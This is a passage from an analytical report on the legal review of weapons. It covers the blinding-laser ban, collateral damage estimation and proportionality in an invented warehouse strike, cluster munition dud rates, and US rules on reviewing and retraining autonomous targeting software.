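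The comparison with ordinary weapons is weaker than it looks, because most people who survive a shell burst keep their sight, while a laser designed to blind would presumably blind people far more often. In questions for law students that accompany the opinion, the ICRC asks whether Overholt overlooked that conventional weapons are not always lethal. It also quotes a 1997 proposal from one of its own projects, under which a weapon would have failed review if its design foreseeably caused a specific permanent disability, or if more than a quarter of its victims died in the field. A laser designed to blind would have failed on the disability criterion, but the ICRC's 2006 handbook contains no such measurable limits.

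Overholt's point about the tank is stronger, but the law arguably already drew such distinctions. On the ICRC's reading, for example, a rule of customary law bans shooting people with bullets that explode inside the human body, but not firing the same bullets at equipment.

By 1995 the United States was close to producing such lasers. That May, Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, published details of ten American tactical laser programmes. The military described the lasers as devices for disrupting binoculars, gunsights and sensors, but the group believed that all of them could also blind people. It had obtained a 1994 army legal review under freedom of information law, and used it to reveal that one of the lasers could burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet (about 900 metres), according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The army hoped for permission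 to start production the following month.

The Pentagon then reversed its policy. Human Rights Watch reported that on 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and supported negotiations for a ban. Governments accepted the contradiction that Overholt had complained of and adopted the ban in Vienna on 13 October, as a protocol to the same 1980 convention that deals with fragments invisible to X-rays. The protocol covers lasers designed to permanently blind the unaided eye, but not incidental blinding by a rangefinder.

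The lawyers of 1988 did not necessarily misread the law. Governments may have recognised in 1995 that deliberate blinding was already contrary to the principles of humanity, or they may have needed a treaty because existing law allowed it. Either way, Overholt had answered the reviewer's question of whether existing law prohibited the weapon, while Perry and the negotiators in Vienna were deciding whether the law should prohibit it. Norway and the United Kingdom also tell their reviewers to consider likely changes in the law, so that the army does not buy weapons it will soon have to scrap. That might not have helped in 1988, when earlier proposals had failed and a ban seemed unlikely. The U.S. Department of Defense now uses blinding lasers as its example of a weapon that is illegal however it is used.

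### How many states review, and who checks them

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but researchers know of fewer than 20 countries that review new weapons. Buchan takes the second figure from a 2019 article, and Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI has given the same one. At most about one party in nine, then, is known to review new weapons. The true number may be higher, since a state can review its weapons without telling anyone, but many parties probably do not meet their obligation to do so.

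Lawyers also disagree about whether states outside the Protocol have to review weapons. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) treats Article 36 as a written version of an older customary duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith. Lawand and colleagues argue similarly that because a state may not use illegal weapons, it has to find out which weapons are illegal. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel, also not a party, praises legal reviews but has not called them a customary obligation. Buchan considers the parties' own poor record under Article 36 an obstacle to calling it custom, but derives a narrower duty, to review a weapon before troops receive it, from the general obligation to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict.

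When states do hold reviews, outsiders seldom see the results. The state that wants the weapon normally appoints the reviewers, supplies most of the evidence and keeps the file. It must share its procedures with the other parties, but no rule requires it to publish its findings. Buchan reports that this secrecy has made people doubt whether states review their weapons rigorously, or at all. A campaign group's request made the 1994 laser review public when the army was weeks from a decision on production.

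The U.S. Department of Defense replies that legal advice to a government is normally confidential, and that a review may contain a manufacturer's trade secrets or classified information. Supporters of self-review can add that an army has its own reason to want an honest answer, because it wastes its money if it buys a weapon that turns out to be unlawful. Inside reviewers can also step in early. The Dutch warn a service when the answer is likely to be no, so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else. This probably prevents some bad purchases, but a withdrawn request leaves no formal rejection to count, so a strict system and a lax one could look much the same to outsiders.

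These are better reasons for withholding a weapon's technical details than for withholding the legal reasoning. Overholt's opinion has been in print since 1993, and readers can judge its arguments even though it doesn't explain how to build a laser. In Sweden, anyone may ask to see the delegation's decisions and any documents that are not classified. W. Hays Parks, who drafted the 1988 opinion, told an expert meeting in 2001 that most American reviews were unclassified and that the public could request them. By 2017, however, the department described such records as generally protected from disclosure. France has recommended that states exchange information about their procedures and agree on best practices, but this would not require any state to publish a review.

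## Targeting law and rules of engagement

In 2003 an international tribunal convicted General Stanislav Galić of war crimes and crimes against humanity for how his army used shells and rifles during the siege of Sarajevo. As Wright recounts in *'Excessive' ambiguity* (2012), shelling and sniper fire killed and wounded thousands of civilians during the 23 months Galić commanded the besieging forces. A weapons reviewer would have had no obvious reason to reject the shells or the rifles.

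Lawyers who approve a type of shell do so before troops receive it, so commanders have to judge each attack. How carefully they can do it depends on the time they have. An ambushed patrol may not be able to look out of its vehicle to check for civilians, but the law still applies to it. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports that experts who met in Quebec in 2016 thought an operations centre could usually make a better judgment when the patrol calls for supporting fire, even in a hurry. For a planned strike, the staff may have days to make that judgment.

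### A planned strike on a warehouse

Suppose an enemy brigade has set up its headquarters in a warehouse at the edge of a town, and a commander wants to bomb it. The distances, numbers of people and limits in this example are invented. The procedure comes mainly from the European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016), which adapts parts of NATO's method.

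The commander must first establish that the warehouse is a military objective. A building qualifies if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The warehouse meets both conditions while a brigade uses it as a headquarters, but if the brigade moved out last week, it is probably a civilian building again. The EU method requires two different ways of identifying the target, such as a drone's camera and intercepted radio traffic, unless somebody is watching it continuously. The commander's duty to verify the target is the same whether an analyst or AI software first suggested it.

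It is harder to say how sure the commander must be. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify the target but gives no percentage. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) notes that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a fixed threshold.

The staff must then look for a weapon that will destroy the headquarters and do as little harm as possible to its neighbours. This duty is separate from proportionality. If a small bomb is available and would destroy the headquarters, the commander may not use a large one that would kill two more people, even if those deaths would not make the attack disproportionate.

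To compare weapons, the staff use collateral damage estimation, a method for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects before anyone approves an attack. Each weapon has a collateral effects radius, which combines the reach of its blast or fragments with its ordinary aiming error. The staff draw this radius around the target and look for civilians and civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and the officer responsible for that level may approve the attack. Otherwise, the staff move to the next level, which involves closer analysis and more restrictions on how the force may attack.

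| Level | What the staff consider | Invented radius | Houses inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon, measured from the edge of the site | 600 m | 70 |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general, measured from the aiming point | 250 m | 18 |
| 3 | One particular weapon, here a small guided bomb | 110 m | 5 |
| 4 | The same bomb, with every practical way of limiting its effects | 45 m | 1 |
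| 5 | The number of civilians the attack would kill or injure | none | 1 |

At level 2 the staff also compare the size of the target with the scatter of unguided weapons. Many ordinary howitzer shells would miss the warehouse. At level 4 the staff can delay the fuze so that the bomb explodes inside the building, choose the direction of approach, or move the aiming point away from the nearest house.

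Some of these measures protect one group of civilians by putting another at greater risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which sets out the American method, recommended at level 4 that artillery shells burst in the air. An air burst does less damage to houses but sends more fragments at anyone outdoors. The recommendation was based on the assumption that civilians would have taken cover indoors, which may be wrong for a farmer in a field.

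A "low" estimate still allows for some risk to civilians. Under CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), the French forces' doctrine, the defence staff decides how much risk is acceptable, for example 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and the limit stays the same from level 1 to level 4. An earlier American edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), set the limit for the first three levels at a 10 per cent chance of a serious or fatal wound, calculated for a person standing in the open in summer clothes. Somebody just outside the radius could therefore face a risk of nearly one in ten, and the staff would still record the estimate as low.

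In the example, one house stands 30 metres from the aiming point, and the staff can't find a way to get it outside the radius. They move on to level 5 and estimate casualties, which requires information about who lives there and when they are at home. Six people sleep in the house, but only two are there during the day. If the bomb would kill or injure half of those present, the estimate is three casualties at night and one by day. The French doctrine sends some targets to level 5 whatever their surroundings, including chemical sites and some installations that serve both civilians and the army. It excludes from the estimate volunteers who take a direct part in the fighting by acting as human shields, but includes people whom the enemy uses as shields against their will.

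The commander must now weigh the expected casualties against the military advantage. A daytime strike is safer for the family, but half of the twelve enemy staff officers are away visiting their units then. The strike would destroy the radios and maps at either time. Suppose the commander decides to strike by day and judges that one civilian casualty is not excessive for putting the headquarters out of action. Striking by day is a precaution that reduces both the expected harm and the military advantage, so the commander cannot simply reuse a judgment made about a night attack.

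According to Gisel, the experts in Quebec noted that armies take these steps in different orders. American forces reduce the expected harm as far as they can and then judge proportionality. Some European forces judge proportionality early and return to it several times. All the experts agreed that, even then, the last step must be a proportionality judgment. Some thought the American order saved effort, while others worried that staff might call an attack proportionate merely because they could do nothing more to reduce the harm.

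The duty to take precautions continues after the decision to attack. Attackers must warn civilians if circumstances permit, but a warning here would also empty the headquarters. The staff must also keep their information up to date. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed analysts to use pictures up to 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested a change. A second family could easily have moved in by then. If the pilot sees a crowd gathering outside the house and the expected harm has become excessive, the pilot or the commander must call off the attack.

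Finally, someone has to approve the strike. An EU operation plan names an approving authority for each level, and if the expected damage exceeds that authority's limit, the request goes to a higher one. It can go as far as the Political and Security Committee, which is made up of member states' ambassadors. The 2015 American instruction split level 5 in two at the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number set in the rules of engagement. If the cut-off is two, the daytime strike, with one expected casualty, stays below it, while the night strike, with three, would count as "high" and go through a special review for sensitive targets. The number of expected casualties can therefore decide who must approve a strike, unlike in the safety engineers' matrix.

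CICDE states that an estimate informs the commander and identifies who may decide on an attack, but neither authorises nor forbids it.

### When the bomb does not work

The staff's calculations all assumed that the bomb would work. The 2015 American method did not account for malfunctions and assumed that weapons, including their guidance systems, "will function as designed". The EU method also leaves out malfunctions. The French doctrine doesn't mention them, but CICDE excludes unpredictable events in general and describes its method as fully compatible with the American one.

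These exclusions do not cover ordinary inaccuracy. The American radii allow for aiming error by using a circle in which 90 per cent of the weapons should land. But the estimate does not include the people who would be hit if a fin jammed and the bomb landed on a bakery 400 metres away.

Safety engineers leave out the harm a weapon does when it works, while targeting staff leave out the harm it does when it fails. The targeting staff have good practical reasons for this, since a bomb without guidance could land in many places and they can't draw a useful circle around all of them. But the engineers, who know how often the guidance fails, don't know about the bakery. The targeting staff do, and neither method requires anyone to consider it together with the failure rate.

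There may also be a legal reason for the omission. Wright cites a group of experts convened by Harvard University, who took "expected" civilian harm to mean harm that is more likely than not. If the guidance fails once in fifty drops (another invented figure), harm from a failure is not expected in any single attack. Because the rule applies to each attack separately, this reading would let a commander who orders fifty such strikes leave malfunctions out of all fifty judgments, even though the chance of at least one failure is about 64 per cent.

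Commanders can still ask about failure rates. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned them that weapon reliability was one of the main reasons why real damage differs from an estimate. The later instruction also left out explosions of fuel or ammunition at the target, and passers-by whose presence nobody could reasonably predict. It exempted tank guns and machine guns from the method because their danger comes mostly from where the rounds land, not from the explosion.

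The instruction did not apply to live-fire training either, because the wartime method permits more risk than is acceptable in training. So an American staff could accept a risk to a family beside an enemy headquarters that the US military would consider too high for civilians near a firing range at home.

### The lawyer in the operations centre

The U.S. Army expects the legal adviser to have a dedicated seat in the operations centre. Before an operation, the lawyer reviews plans and orders, writes their legal annexes, and helps train troops in the rules of engagement. During the operation, the lawyer follows events and supports targeting by "advising and assisting", with particular attention to the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The lawyer must also know what each level of command may authorise and which restrictions apply to which weapons. If the orders include limits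 on a bomb's use that a weapons reviewer recommended, this lawyer should remember them.

At the warehouse, a good adviser might ask who last saw the headquarters staff, whether a smaller bomb is available, and why anyone proposed a night attack. The adviser may tell the commander that the attack would be unlawful, but has no authority to stop it if the commander won't listen. The commander makes the decision and remains responsible for it, even after asking for a lawyer's opinion.

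In EU operations, each country that contributes forces appoints an officer called a "red card holder", who can at any point veto the use of that country's aircraft or guns in an attack. The veto helps the country meet its own legal obligations, but it does not prevent another country's forces from carrying out the attack.

### Orders stricter than the law

The US Department of Defense has standing rules of engagement for all its forces, and subordinate commanders may add stricter ones for a particular mission. An EU force may receive limits beyond what the law requires, because civilian deaths could deprive the operation of public support or drive people to join the enemy.

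Such limits can be severe. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) gives two examples from NATO operations. In Libya in 2011, the alliance's governing council allowed no civilian casualties. In Afghanistan, an August 2010 directive required commanders to determine that no civilians were present before approving a strike, and forbade the attack if they could not assess the risk. Under either rule, the commander in the example could not bomb the warehouse while the family was at home, however valuable the headquarters.

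The experts in Quebec reported that several armed forces require higher approval above a fixed number of expected civilian casualties. In recent conflicts this threshold had fallen from double to single digits and sometimes to zero. Some experts saw advantages in sending the decision upwards, since a senior commander has more staff, more information and less emotional attachment to a target that a team has hunted for weeks. Others replied that this only passes the problem to someone else. Gisel also reports that in some coalitions a country without such a procedure carried out a mission in place of a country that would have needed higher approval.

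The United States removed its cut-off value from doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. The Pentagon maintains that its estimation process is rigorous. Sarah Holewinski, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights, told the publication that such a number forces commanders to discuss what civilian harm is acceptable. That is a good reason to have a number, but staff could come to treat the number as an allowance. Even with a cut-off of two, one expected civilian death may be excessive if the target is a single empty truck.

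The reverse mistake is to treat the rules of engagement as a substitute for the law. Wright, who advised a division headquarters in Iraq in 2007 and 2008, found that American lawyers relied almost exclusively on the rules of engagement. Their training rarely encouraged them to consult the underlying law first. He considered the rules necessary but "far from sufficient". An approved target list might still include a warehouse that the enemy left a week ago, but the list would not make it lawful to bomb what is now an ordinary warehouse. Similarly, the Harvard group said that higher-level approval does not replace the proportionality judgment or make an unlawful attack lawful.

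### How much civilian harm is excessive?

On a pre-deployment course in April 2007, Wright asked a panel of a senior Israeli military lawyer, an ICRC legal adviser and a prominent American commentator whether there was any consensus on what counts as "excessive" civilian harm. Their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience", to harm that was "clearly unreasonable", to harm that was just "unreasonable". These limits are very different, since many attacks could be unreasonable without being clearly so, and some clearly unreasonable ones might not shock anyone's conscience.

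Courts have mostly judged commanders by what a reasonable person would have done. In the Galić case, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Israel's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2006, when it ruled on attacks aimed at individual Palestinian militants. It said a missile strike on a building would be clearly disproportionate if it killed one combatant and killed or injured scores of civilians, but acknowledged that cases between the extremes are hard.

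Additional Protocol I forbids excessive attacks, but the International Criminal Court can convict someone under its statute only if the harm was clearly excessive. An attack can therefore break the treaty without being a crime under the statute. In 1999 NATO bombed the Serbian state television station in Belgrade and killed between ten and seventeen civilians. A committee of the tribunal's prosecutors called the number high but not "clearly disproportionate", and did not recommend prosecution.

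Lawyers disagree about whether some level of civilian harm is too great for any military gain to justify. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol rejects extensive civilian losses in all cases, but the Harvard group thought a very valuable target could justify them. If the enemy headquarters were directing an offensive that would decide the war, the Harvard group's view might permit an attack that the ICRC's would forbid.

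They also disagree about whose judgment counts. The traditional view gives considerable weight to the commander's good-faith assessment, because only the commander knew the situation at the time. But a commander who sincerely thought foreign lives worth little could pass that test. The drawback of a purely objective test is that judges would have to assess the battle from a courtroom. The legal scholar Ian Henderson proposed a combination, which Wright adopts. The commander assesses the expected harm and the military advantage in good faith. The test is then whether a reasonable commander, given those assessments, would find the harm excessive.

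Wright adds a scale. The commander rates both the harm and the advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, and then reads the answer from a table:

| Military advantage | Marginal harm | Moderate harm | Substantial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Proportionate | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
| Moderate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Excessive |
| Substantial | Clearly proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate? |

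The question mark is Wright's own and reflects the dispute over extensive losses. He would resolve that dispute in favour of protecting civilians. When a force is fighting insurgents and needs the population's support, he reads American practice as requiring commanders to hold fire whenever the two ratings are equal.

Wright tests the idea on an enemy position blocking a bridge in a city, with thirty-five soldiers, a tank and four light armoured vehicles. A strike might kill or seriously wound four to nine people in the apartment building next door. Wright does not say whether the strike would be proportionate, but he suggests elsewhere that an armed force might call two to four civilian casualties moderate and five or more substantial. If the commander rates the bridge as a moderate advantage, four casualties would be proportionate and five excessive, so the estimate includes both outcomes.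 If the commander rates it as substantial, the upper part of the range falls in the box with the question mark.

The table helps with lopsided cases and makes commanders explain their ratings. It helps much less when the ratings are in doubt, and Wright offers no measure of military advantage comparable to a count of casualties. Commanders could also reach the answer they want by raising the advantage rating one grade. Some armed forces have used similar tables for years, a few with numbers instead of words. Many of the experts in Quebec found such tables useful as long as a commander still made the decision.

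Agreement is harder to reach on particular attacks. Some of the experts had heard different armies give radically different answers to the same hypothetical case. The experts discussed a strike that would kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of Islamic State, along with two junior commanders and about fifteen civilians. One expert thought the question had no straight answer. Another wondered whether this meant the rule was too imprecise, but most believed it could work while leaving commanders some room for judgment. Gillard similarly describes "excessive" as a wide standard but not an indeterminate one.

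More evidence of how armies apply the standard would help, but it is hard to get. Gillard found that military manuals mostly repeat the treaty or give examples too extreme to be useful. Attacks under stricter rules of engagement also provide little evidence, because an army may call off a strike for political rather than legal reasons. Technologically advanced armies usually record their targeting decisions. Some experts in Quebec wanted governments to publish these records, at least once a war is over, while others feared that future enemies would exploit the information.

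## Cases where a technical failure rate decides a legal question

Targeting staff can leave malfunctions out of their estimate for a single guided bomb because it will probably work. They have less excuse with a cluster munition, a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in mid-air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive charges, called submunitions, over an area. Nearly every time, some submunitions fail to explode and lie in fields and gardens until somebody clears them or sets them off. Engineers would class each dud as a failure, and the number of duds can also determine whether an army may lawfully buy, sell or fire the munition.

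### How many duds?

The American M270 launcher is usually described as firing twelve of the older M26 rockets, each with 644 submunitions, so a full salvo scatters 7,728. How many are left unexploded depends on whose failure rate is right. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, some manufacturers claim a rate of 2 to 5 per cent, while mine clearance specialists have frequently reported 10 to 30 per cent.

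| Failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Duds from one salvo |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Limit in the US policy of 2008 | 77 |
| 2% | Manufacturers, lower figure | 155 |
| 5% | Manufacturers, upper figure | 386 |
| 10% | Clearance specialists, lower figure | 773 |
| 30% | Clearance specialists, upper figure | 2,318 |

Both groups may be reporting honestly. Age, air temperature, soft ground and trees all affect whether a submunition explodes, so a dry test range would probably produce fewer duds than a wet orchard. In a large war, a few percentage points make a large difference. US and British forces used about 1.8 to 2 million submunitions in the first three weeks of combat in Iraq in 2003. A 1 per cent failure rate would leave 18,000 to 20,000 duds, and a 5 per cent rate would leave 90,000 to 100,000.

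The rate also doesn't measure how likely people are to pick up a dud. In Afghanistan, one type of American submunition had the same colour and size as the food packets that aircraft were dropping for civilians. According to the briefing, many people believe that confusion between the two was a major reason the US stopped using cluster munitions there. A better fuze would have left fewer duds, but a different colour might also have made people less likely to pick them up.

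A commander who fires the rocket salvo can expect duds every time, because even at a 1 per cent failure rate, the chance that all 7,728 submunitions explode is practically nil. The argument that harm from a rare malfunction is not "expected" in any single attack therefore does not work here. The commander can't know who will find the duds, or when. The ICRC estimates that 9 to 27 million unexploded submunitions remained in Laos after the American bombing of the 1960s and 1970s, and they have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties. A commander who considered only the deaths likely on the day of an attack would have missed these casualties.

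### A limit of 1 per cent

In a policy of June 2008, the US Department of Defense tried to deal with the problem by limiting the failure rate. Any cluster munition that American forces used after 2018 had to leave less than 1 per cent of its submunitions unexploded, and no official could waive the limit. Until then, using anything less reliable required the approval of a combatant commander, typically the officer in charge of all US forces in one part of the world. The policy called cluster munitions "legitimate weapons with clear military utility", so the department was not conceding that a failure rate of 5 per cent made a munition unlawful. But it did start to change what it bought, and in December 2008 the army decided to stop buying a guided rocket warhead whose submunitions failed up to 5 per cent of the time.

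Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan reversed the policy in November 2017, about a year before the limit would have taken full effect. The department now keeps its older cluster munitions until it has enough better ones, with no deadline, and combatant commanders may approve their use in extreme situations. New purchases must still meet the 1 per cent limit or have advanced features that reduce the danger from duds. In his memorandum, Shanahan cited years of low spending on replacements and the growing capabilities of adversaries, and argued that cluster munitions may do less collateral damage than ordinary warheads alone.

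The reversal let commanders decide what a test result would otherwise have determined. One argument for this is that a commander knows whether the target is a tank column in an empty valley or a gun battery among vegetable plots, and an engineer at a test range doesn't. But the commander is under pressure to win the battle, and the duds may kill people long after the commander has left.

In December 2009, Congress restricted the export of cluster munitions, and later spending laws have repeated the restriction. It forbids a transfer if more than 1 per cent of the submunitions remain unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments", so a seller cannot rely on a test in ideal conditions. However, the law counts only duds that occur "after arming", which may exclude submunitions that never arm. The recipient must also agree to fire only at clearly defined military targets,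 and never where civilians are known to be present. A lawyer needs the failure rate from engineers before advising whether a transfer is legal.

A president can still waive the limit. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine 155 mm cluster shells, the same calibre as the M795, because stocks of ordinary shells were running low. It justified the decision to Congress by citing a section of the Foreign Assistance Act that lets a president waive such restrictions for security reasons.

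Governments agreed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008, and it entered into force in 2010. It bans the use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions, whatever their failure rate. Its exemptions depend on design features, such as electronic self-destruction and the ability to detect and engage a single target. A reviewer in a country that has joined can reject an ordinary cluster munition without seeing test results, because a specific ban ends the review.

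Governments can check a weapon's design more easily than its failure rate. An inspector can open a submunition and look for a self-destruct mechanism, but cannot see how many others like it will fail in mud. But because the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons by design, it bans even a very reliable munition that doesn't fit an exemption. The United States, Russia, China and Israel stayed out of the negotiations. American officials suggested that without cluster munitions most armies would fire more massed barrages, which would probably destroy more infrastructure.

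### Weapons that choose targets by software

Suppose a drone searching a valley for tanks mistakes a combine harvester for one and destroys it, killing the driver. The death is a mishap, because nobody intended it, but the attack may also have been unlawful. An honest mistake about a target does not automatically break the law, but commanders must do everything feasible to verify what they attack. A commander would have trouble showing that they had done so if testers had already seen the drone confuse tanks with farm machinery.

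The main American rules for such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, but "tanks of this model" is too general, so the drone in the valley is autonomous.

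The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to be targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Unlike the safety standard's definition of a mishap, this one specifies whose intention counts. Engineers also can't count unintended engagements on their own. If the drone hits a real tank and the blast kills four people in a nearby house, someone who knows the law and the orders has to judge whether those deaths were within the limits. A deliberate attack on civilians would probably fall outside the definition, because the commander intended that target.

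"Failure" is also defined broadly. Its causes include decoys, jamming, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations, as well as malfunctions and coding errors. If an inflatable tank fools the drone, the system has failed even though no part of it is broken. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It does not mean "never engaging targets", and a successful strike does not automatically count as a hazard. The directive does not specify what level is acceptable.

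Testers must establish that a system works as anticipated in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and must look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges in operation. The system must finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break it off or get input from an operator. Engineers must also apply MIL-STD-882E. A senior research official oversees how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set, but the directive gives no maximum rate of misidentification. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

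Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles, provided they attack objects such as incoming missiles and not people.

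Lawyers carry out a preliminary review before development and another review before fielding, in coordination with the department's General Counsel. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised this waiver as a significant loophole left over from the original 2012 directive. The waiver does not seem to remove the legal review, because a part of the directive that the deputy secretary cannot waive also requires one. Weapons that are exempt from senior approval need a legal review too. Lawmakers have also drafted a provision that would require the defence secretary to give notice of waivers (AGORA, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*).

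Human Rights Watch found that the 2023 edition did not radically alter the policy. One change was to the definition of an autonomous weapon, which now refers to intervention by an "operator" rather than a "human operator", the 2012 wording quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update the directive again within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 2023 text apparently stayed in force after the 3 September deadline. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) described the 2023 text's two-stage review as a current requirement on 23 September. Congress should learn of any change soon, because the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026)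 explains.

### Do legal reviewers need error rates?

A reviewer can judge whether an army can aim a howitzer at a particular target by looking at how far the shells scatter. For the drone, the reviewer can look at how often the software mistakes something else for a tank. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing, the legal review and the senior review all draw on the same evidence. A lawyer who reads only the maker's description of what the software should recognise would be reviewing what the maker intended, without evidence of how often the software gets it wrong.

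One objection is that a rate measured on a test range may mean little elsewhere. Suppose the software correctly flags 95 per cent of enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones. These figures and the two places in the table, each with a thousand vehicles, are invented.

| | Desert front | Busy road |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles | 900 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 100 | 990 |
| Enemy vehicles flagged | 855 | 9 or 10 |
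| Civilian vehicles flagged | 1 | about 10 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are civilian | about 0.1% | about half |

The software and its test report are identical in both places. In the desert, almost every vehicle the software flags is a legitimate target, but on the road an attack on a flagged vehicle is about as likely to hit civilians as soldiers. The reviewer needs to know the two error rates and where the army plans to use the drone. The commander, who can see how much traffic is on the road that day, also needs the rates.

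The reviewer also has no legal limit to compare the rates with. Congress set a maximum failure rate of 1 per cent for exported cluster munitions, but no comparable figure exists for misidentification. A government could set one, though it would face the difficulty shown in the table. A limit on errors per civilian vehicle would allow far more wrong strikes on a busy road than in a desert. A limit on the share of strikes that hit the wrong target would be closer to what the law protects, but testers would have to predict the traffic in a future war.

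Soldiers misidentify people too, and nobody demands a tested error rate from an infantry platoon. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons, even though he recalls his own platoon of US Army Rangers twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains in 2009. If software made fewer mistakes than exhausted soldiers, a very strict limit on its errors could lead to more civilian deaths. But showing that it made fewer would require measuring its errors, so the comparison is a reason to collect the data. Software also repeats its mistakes more systematically than soldiers do. If it mistakes a harvester for a tank, a thousand drones running it may all make that mistake at about the same time.

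Some defence officials worry more about delay. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reported a memorandum of 5 November in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report each case to a task force that coordinates defences against drones. The concern is legitimate, since a drone could kill soldiers at a base while lawyers wait for another month of tests. Hegseth kept the legal reviews and told officials to send completed ones to the General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. But a reviewer will probably find it easier to approve if officials must report every delay and nobody has to report a harmful approval.

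A draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June 2026 would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also turn the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave fewer people to produce the evidence reviewers need.

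### Does retraining require a new review?

Engineers often improve targeting software by retraining it, which means adjusting its learned settings with new examples. Suppose they add pictures from the valley where the drones are flying. The share of enemy tanks the drones recognise rises from 92 to 97 per cent, but the drones also start to mistake grain trailers for rocket launchers. Average performance has improved, and the drone's purpose and warhead are unchanged. Wood and Hamilton warn that small changes to data or training can significantly shift a model's behaviour, often in ways that are hard to trace. Approval of the earlier software is therefore weak evidence about the retrained version.

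Under the directive, a modified system needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that it falls outside the scope of the approval. The army's rule similarly requires a new legal review if the intended use or expected effects change substantially. It isn't obvious that the retrained drone meets either test. Its program code may be unchanged, with only the learned settings different, and the directive does not define "substantially".

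The threshold for testing is lower than the threshold for legal review. Once a system has passed its initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. Engineers will usually learn about a change before lawyers do, and whether lawyers hear of it may depend on how large the engineers think it is. If a change improves overall accuracy, an engineer has little reason to consult a lawyer about how the system handles grain trailers.

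A review after every update would close this gap, but it would be slow. To be 95 per cent confident that the software makes a certain mistake less than once in a thousand times, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without that mistake. They can't simply carry that result over after the next retraining. Wood and Hamilton note that testing can take longer than a company needs to develop the next version.

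Delay can also be dangerous. If the army already knows that its drones attack grain trailers, every day of review leaves it with either the defective version or no drones. The directive requires testers to show that they can reprogram a system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A rule that delayed every correction would defeat the purpose of that requirement.

Wood and Hamilton propose making the review continuous. Armed forces would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which could consult them during development. A lawyer might then learn about the grain trailers while the engineers are still choosing training pictures. At present, a defect found in review just before deployment can force the company to rework every later version built on the same software. Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*,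 also propose oversight throughout a system's life.

Wood and Hamilton want to avoid adding oversight, and their proposal lets companies take the advice at their own discretion. That is its main attraction, but it also means a company in a hurry could ask about the easy questions and not mention the trailers. An adviser who has worked with an engineering team for a year may also find it hard to judge the result impartially. Having a different lawyer sign the final review reduces this problem, but that lawyer needs the test results as well as the adviser's assurance that everything went well.

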